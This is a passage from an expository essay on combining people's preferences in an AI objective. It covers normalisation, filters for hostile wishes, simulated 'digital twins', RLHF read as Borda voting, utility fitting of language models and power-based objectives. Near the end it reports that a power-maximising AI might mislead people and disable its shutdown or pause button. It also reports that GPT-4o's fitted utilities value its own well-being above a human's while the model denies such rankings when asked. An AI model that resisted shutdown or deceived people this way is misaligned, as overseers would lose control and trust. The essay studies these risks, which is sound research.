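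Cederborg also objects to adding utilities after variance normalisation, which gives everyone's utilities the same spread. He imagines a different Bob from Ann's neighbour, who gives the highest utility to one particular successor AI and the lowest to every other option. This Bob wants the present AI to build that successor as soon as possible and put it in complete control. Most people would be nearly as happy with a huge number of slightly different successors, and would find a huge number of others almost as bad as the worst. Their utilities are therefore more spread out than Bob's, so normalisation enormously increases the gap between his preferred option and the rest.

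The more options there are, the more people Bob can outvote. The person who cared about only one outcome in a million could outvote 499 people who liked half of the outcomes and disliked the rest. With N equally weighted options, Bob can outvote about √N ÷ 2 such people, so he can outvote a world of eight billion such people if N is more than about 2.6 × 10²⁰. Cederborg points out that one could design a successor by giving each person's representative any number of votes from 0 to 10²⁰. This family alone contains far more designs than Bob needs. If the AI instead equalises people's average distance from their median utility, he needs only about 16 billion options.

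Bob would have a very strange mind, but the AI has to serve billions of people, and only one of them needs to be like him. A fanatic who would accept more than one option could have the same power if he had a long list of exact demands and few enough options met them all.

Range normalisation would stop Bob, because his best option could count for no more than anyone else's. Grouping similar successors together before measuring the spread would also take away most of his power, by ignoring the distinctions he cares about. But designers would have to decide which distinctions to ignore for everybody else too. Neither remedy protects Carl from the townspeople who would each slightly enjoy his exile.

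### Leaving hostile wishes out

A filter that deletes wishes for other people to suffer could miss some hostile wishes. In the discussion of his post, Cederborg argues that no list of hostile wishes will be complete. He describes George, who wants an AI to punish heretics but may have no interest in their suffering as such. George might ask the AI to put heretics in whatever situation would make George himself feel the most regret, without mentioning how they would feel. The filter could also miss the wishes of people who object to any AI that fails to punish heretics because they think such an AI is unethical.

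A stricter filter would delete every wish about other people. It would remove George's, but also a mother's wish for her son to recover, and Ann and Ben's horror at a plan to kill Carl for his land. Animals and future people, whose own preferences may not count at all, would lose the protection they get from people who care about them. The filter would also need a definition of a wish about other people. That definition would have to settle whether Carl's wish to sleep counts, since he can sleep only if other people don't drive past his window.

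Cederborg favours a different safeguard: giving each person meaningful influence over which preferences about them the AI adopts. Carl would have a special say over any plan to exile him, whatever the reasons for it. Cederborg considers this safeguard necessary for safety but far from sufficient. He argues that without it, people have no reason to expect an AI built from everyone's wishes to help rather than hurt them.

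This seems too strong. If most people wish Carl mildly well, an average with limits on each person's influence will usually favour him too, though this isn't guaranteed. The safeguard also has drawbacks. Almost everything a powerful AI does affects somebody, so the AI would have to decide whether the bypass counts as a matter about Carl and whether a violent man can refuse to be locked up. If the special say amounts to a veto, the AI may be able to do very little.

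### Making one person live every life

We could have a single person choose as if they would have to live everyone's life, including the victims', instead of filtering wishes. That person would have a selfish reason not to persecute anybody. Such rules, called aggregative principles, combine everyone's lives into one and predict which option a self-interested human would choose. They don't need a welfare function because they don't add up utilities.

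Thought experiments combine people's lives in several ways. In William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022), one person lives every life in turn, in order of birth. In Harsanyi's version, the person has an equal chance of being anyone. In Rawls's, the person doesn't know who they will be and can't assign probabilities to the possibilities.

In Harsanyi's version of the bypass example, the person has a one-third chance of being Carl. Someone who wanted the highest expected rating would build the bypass, while a more cautious person might keep the old road. The person's attitude to risk therefore serves the same purpose as Hibbard's function f.

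Under certain conditions, these principles lead to the same choices as familiar welfare functions. Suppose the person living every life in turn maximises a utility function, and the utility of a series of lives is the sum of the utilities of the separate lives. Their choices will then maximise total utility, provided the total uses those same utilities. Under similar conditions, choices under the equal-chance version maximise average utility, and choices under Rawls's version maximise the minimum utility.

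People meet these conditions only roughly. They tend to give later years less weight, and they usually value a second reading of *Moby-Dick* less than the first. They may also prefer a life that improves to one that gets worse. The usual claim that the two approaches will therefore mostly agree in practice is plausible for ordinary decisions. But the proof covers only exact agreement, and it sets no limit on how much the choices could differ when the conditions fail.

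Giving an AI one human utility function has some attractive results. Many people would prefer something between a short ecstatic life and an almost endless one that was barely worth living, so the AI could avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. If the person would never torture an innocent human being, whatever the reward, neither would the AI, whereas an AI that maximises a sum of utilities will do so if the benefits to others are large enough.

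Other differences are harder to defend. Suppose Ann was born before Ben, and the AI can give them utilities of either 0.80 and 0.71 or 0.50 and 0.70. Both are better off with the first pair, but someone who had to live Ann's life and then Ben's might choose the second because it gets better over time. The AI would then make both of them worse off for the sake of an improvement that nobody experiences.

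A more general objection is that the AI would copy human irrationality. Francene, whose preferences about holidays were circular, could also have circular preferences about whole societies. An AI that chose as she does might keep rebuilding the world, using up resources at every step, and end up where it started. It could also choose differently because someone described the same options in different words.

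One reply is that people rarely make such bad mistakes, and most manage their lives reasonably well. Another is to correct the person's biases before asking them to choose. But the more designers correct, the less the corrected person resembles a human being, and these principles appeal largely because they leave the choice to someone recognisably human. After enough corrections, designers are extrapolating again, and have to say which version of the person has the right to decide.

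They would also have to decide whose choices to predict. A cautious Ann and a reckless Ben could make different decisions about the same society, and if the AI combined their decisions, it would need a rule for doing so. Both would have very little basis for their decisions, because no real person has ever had to choose how to spend 560 billion years, the total for eight billion lives of 70 years each.

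## How well simulated people stand in for real ones

An AI that averages people's answers depends on its models of those people, however it does the averaging. Hibbard's agent shows a simulated Ann a possible future and asks her to rate it. Her rating could mislead the AI because the model may not answer as the real Ann would if she saw the same future. The real Ann might also misjudge the future because, as Hibbard admits, she would be looking at it instead of living in it.

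Researchers have studied the first problem with language models, mostly by checking whether a simulated person answers survey questions as the real one does.

### A thousand interviewed people

For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants also filled in surveys, played games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. The researchers then gave a language model each person's material and told it to answer as that person.

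The first version of the study reported that the simulations matched people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey, 85% as well as people matched their own answers two weeks later. The latest revision uses Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from the company Anthropic. The model never saw a participant's answers to the questions it was predicting. Here is how often each method gave the participant's exact answer:

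| Method | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 35% |
| Giving everyone the most common answer | 59.3% |
| Simulation from demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from the interview and surveys | 72.8% |
| The participants themselves, two weeks later | 79.5% |

The best simulations matched people's answers about 92% as well as people matched their own answers when asked again. Predicting the most common answer for everyone scores 75% on the same measure, so the simulations closed about two thirds of the gap between that guess and people's own consistency.

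Hibbard wants to observe everybody closely for a long time, but more observation may not help much. When Park and colleagues deleted four fifths of each interview, the accuracy of their simulations fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

The interviews and surveys didn't help predict what people did with money. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations' choices in the games were off by 0.29 on average. Simulations that had only demographic facts were off by 0.27, and predicting that everyone would make the average choice was off by 0.28. What people say about themselves may therefore predict their other answers well, but their actions less well.

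Five of the authors have ties to companies that simulate people. They designed the study and collected the data before founding those companies, but made the revisions afterwards.

### Predicting individuals

Researchers call a model of a specific person a digital twin. The public dataset Twin-2K-500 contains more than 500 answers from each of about 2,000 Americans. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), the first twins built from it were 71.7% accurate, about 88% of the rate at which people repeat their own answers.

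Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave these twins a harder test. They invited the same people back for 19 new studies, on subjects from privacy to luxury goods, and compared 1,784 of them with their twins on 164 outcomes. An answer that was one point off on a scale from 1 to 7 counted as 83% accurate. On this measure the twins scored 74.8%, simulations given only 14 demographic facts about each person scored 74.6%, and random answers scored 62.9%. The twins were a little better than the demographic simulations at telling people apart. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, their answers had an average correlation of 0.20 with the real people's answers, compared with 0.15 for the demographic simulations.

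A twin can be accurate without capturing much about its person. Suppose everyone rates a proposal between 0.5 and 0.7. A program that predicts 0.6 for everybody is never off by more than 0.1, although it uses no information specific to any person. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) compared language models with this kind of guess in four datasets, and the guess did better in all of them, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100.

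People's inconsistency doesn't explain this failure. Participants in Twin-2K-500 answered some questions twice, about four weeks apart, and 61% of the variation in how they differed from the average persisted. The twins' predictions accounted for about 5% of the variation. Most of what persisted was specific to particular questions, as when someone likes jazz more than most people but coriander less. The twins captured about a tenth of this part, while people's own earlier answers to the same questions captured 58%, so a better model could predict more of it.

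Park and colleagues' simulations did better than always guessing the most common answer, probably in part because they could use people's answers to other questions in the same survey. The results from Twin-2K-500 fit this explanation. By Ahn and colleagues' figures, the twins captured about a quarter of the question-specific differences on ten questions about policies, but less than 1% on 29 other questions. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found a similar weakness with personality questionnaires, where the models mostly gave answers close to those typical of the population, though GPT-4 did better for some traits.

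Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, trained a language model called Centaur on more than 10 million choices made by 60,092 people in 160 psychology experiments, instead of on people's descriptions of themselves. For people who weren't in the training data, Centaur typically gave a probability of 64% to the choice they made, compared with 57% for specialised psychological models. But it predicts each choice from the person's earlier choices in the same experiment, and Ann has made no earlier choices about a future she has never seen. Peng and colleagues found that twins built on Centaur did worse than twins built on a general-purpose model.

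### Averages and flattened differences

A plain average doesn't require accuracy about individuals. If the AI swapped Ann's and Ben's ratings, the average would stay the same. The simulations only need to get each future's average rating right.

In Peng and colleagues' studies, the twins' average answer typically differed from the real average by about a third of a standard deviation. The researchers estimate that averaging the answers of ten real people would be about as accurate. If people's ratings of the bypass have a standard deviation of 0.25, an error of this size is about 0.09, more than twice the difference between the bypass and the old road. The error would do less harm if the twins overrated both roads, or underrated both, by similar amounts.

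Rules that protect people who are badly off also need the differences between people to be right, and simulated people are too much alike. The twins' answers varied less than the real ones on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Ahn and colleagues analysed most of the same questions and found that the typical spread was 63% of the real one. Here is what happens to the road decision if the simulations flatten everybody's ratings by that much:

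| | Ann | Ben | Carl | Mean | Mean of the square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass, real ratings | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Old road, real ratings | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| Bypass, flattened | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Old road, flattened | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.75 |

The means don't change, but Carl now seems much less unhappy about the bypass, so an AI that used the square-root rule to protect him would build it. Park and colleagues' best simulations had 87% of the real spread in answers to the General Social Survey. With that much spread, the AI would still keep the old road.

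### From surveys to unfamiliar futures

Simulated people already seem less accurate when the questions are new, and the AI has to ask them about worlds that differ from ours far more than one survey differs from another.

*Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, by Morris, Leff and Enns, found that simulated respondents came within about two percentage points of real polls on approval of Donald Trump and on voting for Congress. On newer or less prominent questions, they were off by as much as 12.8 points. The report comes from a survey company with an interest in keeping human respondents, but Peng and colleagues found something similar. People tend to stick with a preselected option. Their simulated people did this strongly in a famous experiment but not in a new one, probably because the language model had read about the famous one.

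Extra training doesn't necessarily help with new questions either. Ahn and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained on people's answers in 170 social science studies. It accounted for 7.6% of the variation in how people differed from the average in those studies, but only 0.7% in 40 new ones. A general-purpose model without this training accounted for 1.8% in the new studies.

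On the other side, Centaur predicted people's answers to logic problems better than the model it was built from, even though its training data contained no experiments on logical reasoning. The AI that Hibbard imagined would also be far more capable than any of these systems. Accurate simulation may still be possible, but the results so far give little reason to assume that a model that predicts opinions about taxes will also predict opinions about a world without work.

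Researchers could test this further by showing real people detailed simulations of strange futures and checking whether the models of those people give the same ratings. This wouldn't show whether people would think the same after living in those futures. For smaller changes, such as moving to another country, researchers could compare people's ratings before and after. Nobody can do this for a future the AI is considering for the first time, and by the time people have lived in it, it may be too late to choose another.

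### Futures that the models overrate

High average accuracy is less reassuring when an AI uses a model to search for the best future, because the more futures the AI compares, the more likely it is to find one that the model badly overrates. Suppose a model rates futures exactly as Ann would, except for one in a million, which it rates 1 and she would rate 0. Its average error is one millionth. If the AI compares a thousand futures, there is a 0.1% chance that at least one of these misrated futures is among them. If it compares ten million, the chance is above 99.99%. If one is among them, the AI will choose it over a future that Ann would rate 0.9.

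Averaging over many people helps only if the models of those people make different mistakes. Digital twins all run on the same language model. Peng and colleagues found that the twins' answers were closer to what the model answered with no information about anybody than to what the real people answered. If one twin misjudges a future, most of the others could therefore misjudge it in the same way.

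Some of the shared errors are worrying. The twins were more willing than real people to accept algorithms that make hiring decisions, and they rated targeted online advertising as less intrusive. If simulated people also overrate worlds where machines make more of the decisions, an AI that searches for high ratings will tend to find such worlds.

The top reply to Dolores said that without some check on who answers, the AI would turn everyone into little cards that read "I am as happy as can be". The cards are an extreme example of a high score that reflects nothing good. Asking people's present selves rules out the cards if the models judge them correctly, but the models still have blind spots.

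The AI could search less hard. If it picked at random from the best 1% of ordinary futures, the chance of picking one that fools the model completely would be at most one in 10,000, but it would give up most of the benefit of finding the best future. Designers could instead show the chosen future to real people before the AI acts. This would catch many of the models' mistakes, but not those that the real Ann would make too.

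### Showing the future and wording the question

Designers also have to decide which part of a future people see. If the simulated Carl visits the bypass at noon, he may find a quiet road and rate the bypass 0.5. If he visits at three in the morning, when lorries pass his window, he rates it 0.1. With Ann's and Ben's ratings unchanged, the bypass averages 0.73 in the first case and 0.60 in the second. An AI that knew when the visits took place would have a reason to keep the lorries away at those times.

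Simulated people may be more sensitive to such details than real ones. Park and colleagues ran experiments that varied one detail of a situation, such as whether a harmful act seemed intentional. The typical effect on the simulated people was about five times as large as on the participants, even when the simulations used both interviews and surveys. Part of the reason is that the researchers measured each effect relative to the spread of people's answers, which is too small in the simulations. A simulated Ann might therefore change her rating of a future a lot because of a detail the real Ann would hardly notice.

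Researchers' small choices also affect accuracy. Enns reports in *Synthetic Sampling Report II* that newer models and more information about people sometimes made simulated survey answers less accurate. One such change produced an error of 11.3 percentage points on attitudes to immigration.

A question can also be too vague to have a correct answer. A commenter thought Dolores's veto, which asks about a "valid continuation", had this problem, and said one might as well ask, "is this a wakalix?" A real person could refuse to answer, but a model that must output yes or no can't, and the AI will use whatever it outputs.

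The AI could show each future in many ways, ask several versions of each question and average the results. That would reduce the influence of any one tour or wording, but someone would still have to choose the tours and wordings. If every tour lasts an hour, for example, none will show that life in that future becomes unbearable after ten years. Longer tours would help, but the simulated Ann would then have to live through more of what she is judging.

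### When a simulation may be a person

The simulated people aren't on Hibbard's list, so if they can suffer, his utility function counts their suffering only where the people on the list object to it. The top reply to Dolores had raised this problem too, pointing out that the models "may themselves be people" and wouldn't be living the best possible lives.

Nick Bostrom calls such cases "mind crime" in *Superintelligence* (2014). He imagines an AI that creates trillions of conscious simulations to learn about human psychology, exposes them to various situations and destroys them once it has nothing more to learn from them. Unlike most of the disasters in his book, this one would happen inside the computer, so people outside it might not notice, even if the AI treated them well.

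If the AI compares a million futures and the simulated Ann spends an hour in each, she has about 114 years of experience in total, longer than the life the AI is trying to improve. She would spend many of those hours in terrible futures. Each simulated future may also contain detailed models of the people who live there, whose experience would not be limited to an hour.

Whether any of this matters morally depends on whether a simulation can be conscious, which philosophers dispute, and on how detailed it must be to predict a person's answers. Accurate predictions don't always require anything like a mind. Park and colleagues also tested decision trees, a statistical method that sorts people by a series of simple questions. These matched 72.6% of the survey answers, almost the same as the best simulations with Claude Opus 5.5. But the trees learned from other participants' answers to the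 same question, and nobody has answered questions about a future that only the AI has imagined. To predict Ann's reaction to something new, a model may have to reproduce much more of what goes on in her mind.

Designers may therefore face a trade-off, because simpler models are less likely to be people but also less likely to produce correct answers. Extracting a utility function doesn't necessarily avoid this trade-off, since Yudkowsky's extrapolation and Ku's program both work out how people would develop under different conditions, and they might do so by running detailed simulations of those people.

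### Questioning a model or reading it

A commenter suggested to Dolores that an AI might avoid running simulated people through terrible futures if it could read their values directly from the models. The commenter assumed that an AI that carries out every step of a model's reasoning must know what the steps mean. Dolores doubted that the steps would break down into parts a person would recognise as reasons, and the commenter agreed that if they didn't, questioning the model was the best option.

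Dolores's doubt fits today's language models well, but there are some hints that their inner workings could tell us about people. Binz and colleagues found that training Centaur on human choices also made its internal states better at predicting people's brain activity, even though it wasn't trained on brain data. But *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions whether reproducing people's behaviour shows that a model works as they do. If the model doesn't reach its answers in the same way as Ann, values read from the internal states of a simulated Ann may be the language model's rather than hers. Questioning the simulation avoids this problem, because it only requires the answers to be right.

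Even someone who could inspect an exact copy of Ann's brain would need assumptions about which parts of her thinking are beliefs, goals or mistakes, as Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example illustrates. Inspecting a model of a person therefore has the same main difficulty as extracting a utility function from behaviour, though it provides much better evidence.

Dolores agreed that reading values directly would be better if it worked, partly because it would take less computing. Designers could begin with questions and switch to reading values directly later. Dolores thought the AI might even make the switch itself, to maximise its utility function better. That seems too hopeful, because an AI that maximises people's predicted answers only has a reason to find a faster way to predict those answers. If it read the simulated Ann's mind and found that her answer was a mistake, it would have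 no reason to act on what she really valued.

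## Training language models on combined human preferences

Companies already combine many people's judgements when they train language models, though nobody has built an AI that maximises an average of simulated people's ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, which scores answers, to predict the raters' choices. They train the language model to produce answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from how it wrote before.

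The reward model resembles a utility function, but it scores answers, while Hibbard's agent scores whole futures. The finished language model runs without the reward model and retains only the tendencies that scored well in training. A mistake in combining the raters' judgements is therefore less dangerous here than in an AI that searches for the highest-scoring future, but it can still show what goes wrong when designers combine people's preferences without choosing a rule for it.

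### Votes without strength

The choices come from many people, but the usual fitting method treats them as if one person had made them all, with some random errors. The reward model gets no information about who made which choice. The method assumes that the odds of preferring answer x to answer y are e^(u(x) − u(y)), much like the formula for Ann's walks.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the data. They prove that, with enough data and every pair compared equally often, the reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, which here means an answer's average probability of beating each other answer. RLHF therefore uses a voting rule even if its developers didn't choose one.

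In one of their examples, a company trains a chatbot to help school students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps American students with low incomes. With some invented utilities, the example looks like this:

| | Share of users | Answer with the grant | Answer without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richer students | 80% | 0.5 | 0.6 |
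| Poorer students | 20% | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Average utility | | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Votes, if everyone picks the answer they prefer | | 20% | 80% |

The reward model gives the higher score to the answer without the grant, even though that answer has the lower average utility. This happens because each student casts one vote, regardless of how much the answer affects them. A poorer student loses 0.9 from it, while a richer one gains 0.1.

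The Borda count ranks answers by average utility if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same pattern for every answer. Random mistakes might meet this condition, but differences caused by a grant that only some students need do not. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the reward model can rank two answers wrongly even if, in every pair, most people prefer the answer with the higher average utility. They also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from such comparisons alone, no matter how many there are.

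One advantage of ignoring the strength of preferences is that a utility monster gets only one vote. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that serving the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. But voting doesn't remove the incentive to lie, since raters can sometimes gain under the Borda count by misreporting their preferences.

Researchers developed a method in which the reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single one. They tested it on a public dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model trained on all the data preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time. When the researchers judged each answer by the bottom of its predicted range, one version of their method preferred the harmful answer 13%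 of the time. Its accuracy in judging helpfulness on ordinary requests was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

Judging an answer by the bottom of its range is close to maximin, which ranks answers only by their lowest rating. This worked well here because an answer that is very helpful to a criminal should lose to a refusal. In other disagreements, the same rule could let a few raters block an answer that nearly everybody wants.

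### How much average utility can be lost

Raters' mistakes can improve the result. If raters choose the worse answer less often when the difference in utility is large, their votes contain some information about how strong their preferences are. Suppose the odds of choosing the better answer are e^(β × the difference in utility), so that a higher β means fewer mistakes. In the grant example, the answer with the grant gets 42% of the votes if β is 10, but wins with 53% if β is 2.

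Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, used this model of noisy choice to work out how much average utility a training method can lose. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio between the best average utility any permitted model could achieve and the average utility of the model the method produces. A distortion of 1 means nothing is lost, and a distortion of 2 means people may get only half the average utility they could have had.

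Some loss is unavoidable. Suppose there are many possible answers, and β is 5. One person in five gives answer A a utility of 1 and every other answer 0. The other four give A 0 and every other answer 0.1. The minority nearly always votes for A, while the majority votes against it only 62% of the time, so A wins almost exactly half of its comparisons, as do the other answers. The votes look as though nobody cares which answer the model gives, even though A has an average utility of 0.2 and the others have 0.08.

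If each rater compares only one pair, no method can find A except by luck. Gölz and colleagues prove that, when there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below:

(β ÷ 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) ÷ (1 − e^(−β))

This is about 2.5 when β is 5 and about 5 when β is 10. If each rater compared several pairs, a clever method might detect that the same people kept choosing A. But the limit still applies to many standard voting rules, including the Borda count.

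The penalty for moving away from the original model can make RLHF much worse. Suppose β is 10 and the possible answers are x, y and z. Out of every 1,000 people, 999 give z a utility of 1, x 0.1 and y 0, while the remaining person gives y 1 and the others 0. Nearly all the comparisons are between z and one of the other answers. People choose x over z about 6 times in 10,000, and y over z about 10 times, because one person in 1,000 strongly prefers y. RLHF therefore scores y above x, although x has an average utility of 0.1 and y only 0.001.

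This would be harmless if the model could learn to give answer z, which has the highest score. But if the original model almost never gives z, and the penalty keeps it from changing much, RLHF will train it to give y instead of x. People then get about a hundredth of the average utility they could have had.

An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback avoids this. It looks for a model whose answers raters would choose at least half the time over those of any other permitted model. The permitted models include the one with the highest average utility, so the chosen model's average utility can't be too much lower. Gölz and colleagues prove that this method achieves the lowest distortion in the formula above, regardless of which pairs the raters compare or how tight the limit on changing the model is.

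These are worst cases rather than measurements of real chatbots. The example with three answers also depends on raters comparing answers the model would hardly ever give, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be without such a mismatch. But the grant example shows that even an ordinary population can lose some average utility.

Asking raters for numbers instead of votes would recover average utility if the numbers were comparable between people. The calculation of distortion already assumes a common scale, because it treats people who choose more consistently as having stronger preferences. If Ann chooses more carefully than Ben, her preferences count for more than his even if they care equally.

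Distortion also takes average utility as the ideal, so even a method with a distortion of 1 would build the bypass past Carl's window. Later work, such as *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026), considers distortion for groups.

### Fitting utilities to a model's choices

Training may also give a language model something like preferences of its own. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to extract a utility function from each of 23 models, much as others have hoped to extract one from people.

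They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed a model two outcomes at a time and made it choose one, asking 20 times for each pair and swapping the order halfway. They then fitted a bell curve to each outcome, with a mean for its utility and a variance for how much that utility fluctuates. The model should prefer x to y with probability:

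Φ((mean of x − mean of y) ÷ √(variance of x + variance of y))

Φ converts a distance on the standard bell curve into a probability. If x has a mean of 1, y has a mean of 0.2 and both variances are 0.5, the distance is 0.8, so the model should choose x about 79% of the time.

To test the fit, they used the utilities to predict choices between pairs they had left out of the calculation. For GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, the utilities predicted 92% of these choices, compared with 50% for random guessing. The fit was generally better for models that scored higher on a standard test of knowledge. More capable models also had fewer circular preferences like Francene's, and their utilities for gambles were closer to the expected utility of the prizes.

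The utilities had some disturbing implications. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Yet such models deny ranking people by nationality when asked directly.

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that large models have values "in a meaningful sense". They found that the utilities of GPT-4o and a smaller version stayed similar when they translated the questions into six other languages, reworded them, added typing errors, relabelled the options or placed the questions after long software tasks.

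The results were less stable when the researchers swapped the order of the two options, because models sometimes chose whichever came first. GPT-4o did this when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but it took the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues therefore interpret always choosing the first option as a sign of indifference, and averaging over both orders does make the utilities fit better. This reading is plausible, but it means that part of the coherence depends on how the researchers interpret the answers.

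Instructions to play a role have a much larger effect. Mazeika and colleagues also had one model answer as various American politicians. Its utilities as Bernie Sanders and as Donald Trump correlated at only 0.13. So the fitted utilities may describe the character that a model is playing, and the helpful assistant may be just its usual character. A coherent character can still matter if it determines what the model does. But when the models answered open-ended questions, even the largest gave their highest-utility option only a little over 60% of the time.

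Models can also interpret the wording differently. A model that believes cancer has already been cured may give a low utility to the outcome "cancer has been cured", because it would change nothing. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that this makes different models' utilities hard to compare. The models they tested are from 2024 or earlier, so the trend may not continue in current ones.

### Retraining a model to agree with simulated citizens

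Mazeika and colleagues then tried to replace a model's preferences with those of a group of people. They used a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to simulate a citizens' assembly, a randomly chosen group that discusses a public question and makes recommendations. For each question, Llama played six American citizens, each with a randomly assigned political party and an age, job, income and other details from census data. Each citizen voted for one of two outcomes.

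The researchers retrained a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 10,196 of these questions so that its probability of choosing each outcome matched the outcome's share of the votes. To preserve its other abilities, they also trained it to keep its internal states on ordinary text close to those of the original model. On 2,550 held-out questions, its agreement with the majority of the citizens rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. Its preferences on American policies also moved away from those of other language models, which tend to lean left.

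This shows that developers can train a model to reproduce a group's combined preferences. But all the questions came from the same 373 outcomes, and each outcome appeared in about 55 training questions on average, so the test mostly measured whether the model could compare familiar outcomes in new pairs. The retrained model also chose its highest-utility option less often in open-ended questions (30.0%, down from 36.6%), so its new preferences may have influenced its other answers less than its old ones did.

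The citizens voted separately, so the simulation left out the discussion that real assemblies rely on. Six votes are also a small sample. If 60% of all such citizens prefer an outcome, six of them chosen at random will give it a majority only 54% of the time, tie 28% of the time, and vote the other way 18% of the time. Training on thousands of questions can reduce this noise, but it can't recover how much an outcome matters to each citizen, because every vote counts the same.

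The simulated citizens may also have differed from real ones, especially since the model had only a few demographic facts about each. Mazeika and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept. It is better evidence that retraining works than that anyone has found the right preferences to train on.

### Giving people power to reach their own goals

An AI could try to ensure that people can get whatever they want, without asking what that is. Heitzig and Potham (2025) propose such an objective in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*. They define a person's power as her ability to reach a wide range of possible goals. The AI needs a model of how the world works and how well people make decisions, but it doesn't try to learn their actual goals.

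With the settings from their experiment, the calculation goes as follows:

1. For each person and each goal she might have, the AI estimates the probability that she would reach it if she tried, allowing for her mistakes and other people's behaviour.
2. It squares these probabilities and adds them up to get X, which measures how many goals she can reliably reach.
3. It calculates 1 ÷ X for each person and adds up the results. A smaller sum is better.
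4. It raises the sum to the power 1.1 and adds up the results over time, giving later moments slightly less weight. It tends to choose actions that keep this total low, but doesn't always take the very best one.

If Ann can reach any of four goals for certain, her X is 4. If she has only a 50% chance of reaching whichever one she chooses, her X is 4 × 0.5², or 1, so the AI has a reason to make her options reliable. The AI then adds up 1 ÷ X across people, and a lower total is better, which favours equality. If Ann and Ben can each reach four goals for certain, the total is 0.25 + 0.25, or 0.5. If Ann can reach eight and Ben two, it is 0.125 + 0.5, or 0.625.

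This deals with several earlier problems. Everyone's power is on the same scale because it consists of probabilities, so nobody can become a utility monster by wanting something intensely. The AI also gains nothing by changing what people want, because their actual wants don't enter the calculation. Applying an exponent above 1 to the yearly sum discourages the AI from sacrificing people's power at one time to increase it at another.

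Heitzig and Potham work out how such an AI would behave in simple situations. It would offer people many options, but would limit the number to keep mistakes down. In one model the best number of options is e^b − 1, where b measures how reliably a person chooses, so it would offer about 19 to someone whose b is 3. It would make public commitments, for example by labelling its buttons, because people can use it better when they know what it will do. If people gave the wrong command 10% of the time, it might ask for confirmation twice before obeying.

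They also ran a small simulation of a robot and a person on a grid. The person wanted to reach a square behind a locked door, but the robot didn't know this. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. The simulation shows that an AI can learn to be helpful without guessing what someone wants. But it included only one person, so it didn't test how the objective divides power between people.

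That division can fail to protect a person's last choice when several other people gain. Heitzig and Potham chose their formula so that no gain to one person who already has at least two options can justify taking away another person's last choice. Suppose Carl has two options and the AI reduces them to one. His 1 ÷ X rises from 0.5 to 1, and no gain for Ann can make up for that if she already has two options. But if Ann and Ben both go from two options to eight, their numbers fall by 0.75 in total, which is more than Carl's increase of 0.5. The AI would then take away Carl's choice to benefit Ann and Ben.

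An AI that ignores what people want may also take away the one thing they care about. If the bypass made it impossible for Carl to sleep at home but let him reach twenty new places, the AI might count the bypass as an increase in his power. The result would depend on the designers' list of possible goals. If they listed a quiet night once and each destination separately, the destinations would outweigh the quiet night. The list therefore affects the result in much the same way as the list of outcomes does in normalisation.

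Heitzig and Potham point out further risks. The AI might mislead people about one another's likely behaviour if false beliefs helped them reach more goals. It might disable the button that destroys it, and sometimes even its pause button, because people would lose a useful assistant. It might also gain more power than the people it was helping, for example through research whose results only it could understand. They think the approach might be safer than maximising utilities, but ask other researchers to look thoroughly for flaws. The approach also leaves open who counts as human and how many people there should be.

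### Standards that people negotiate

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* rejects the idea that one AI should maximise any combination of everyone's preferences. One reason is that the preferences developers collect may not measure what the developers want to maximise. For example, if most users say they would enjoy a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted stories, their answers don't show whether building the chatbot would be right. Similarly, if most raters don't notice a certain kind of discrimination, a model trained on the majority's judgement will probably cause harm.

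The paper also gives practical reasons. An AI that planned for everybody would face the same problem that economists have long attributed to central planners, who can't gather and process enough information about what people want. The companies and governments able to build such an AI also have their own interests, so it would probably end up serving its creators.

The alternative is to have many AI systems, each following standards that suit its role. A self-driving car should obey the rules of the road, and an assistant should help its user without harming other people. The people affected would negotiate these standards and could give some groups more say on particular issues. For example, copyright holders might get a veto over the copying of their work, and the people most exposed to a harm might decide what counts as harmful.

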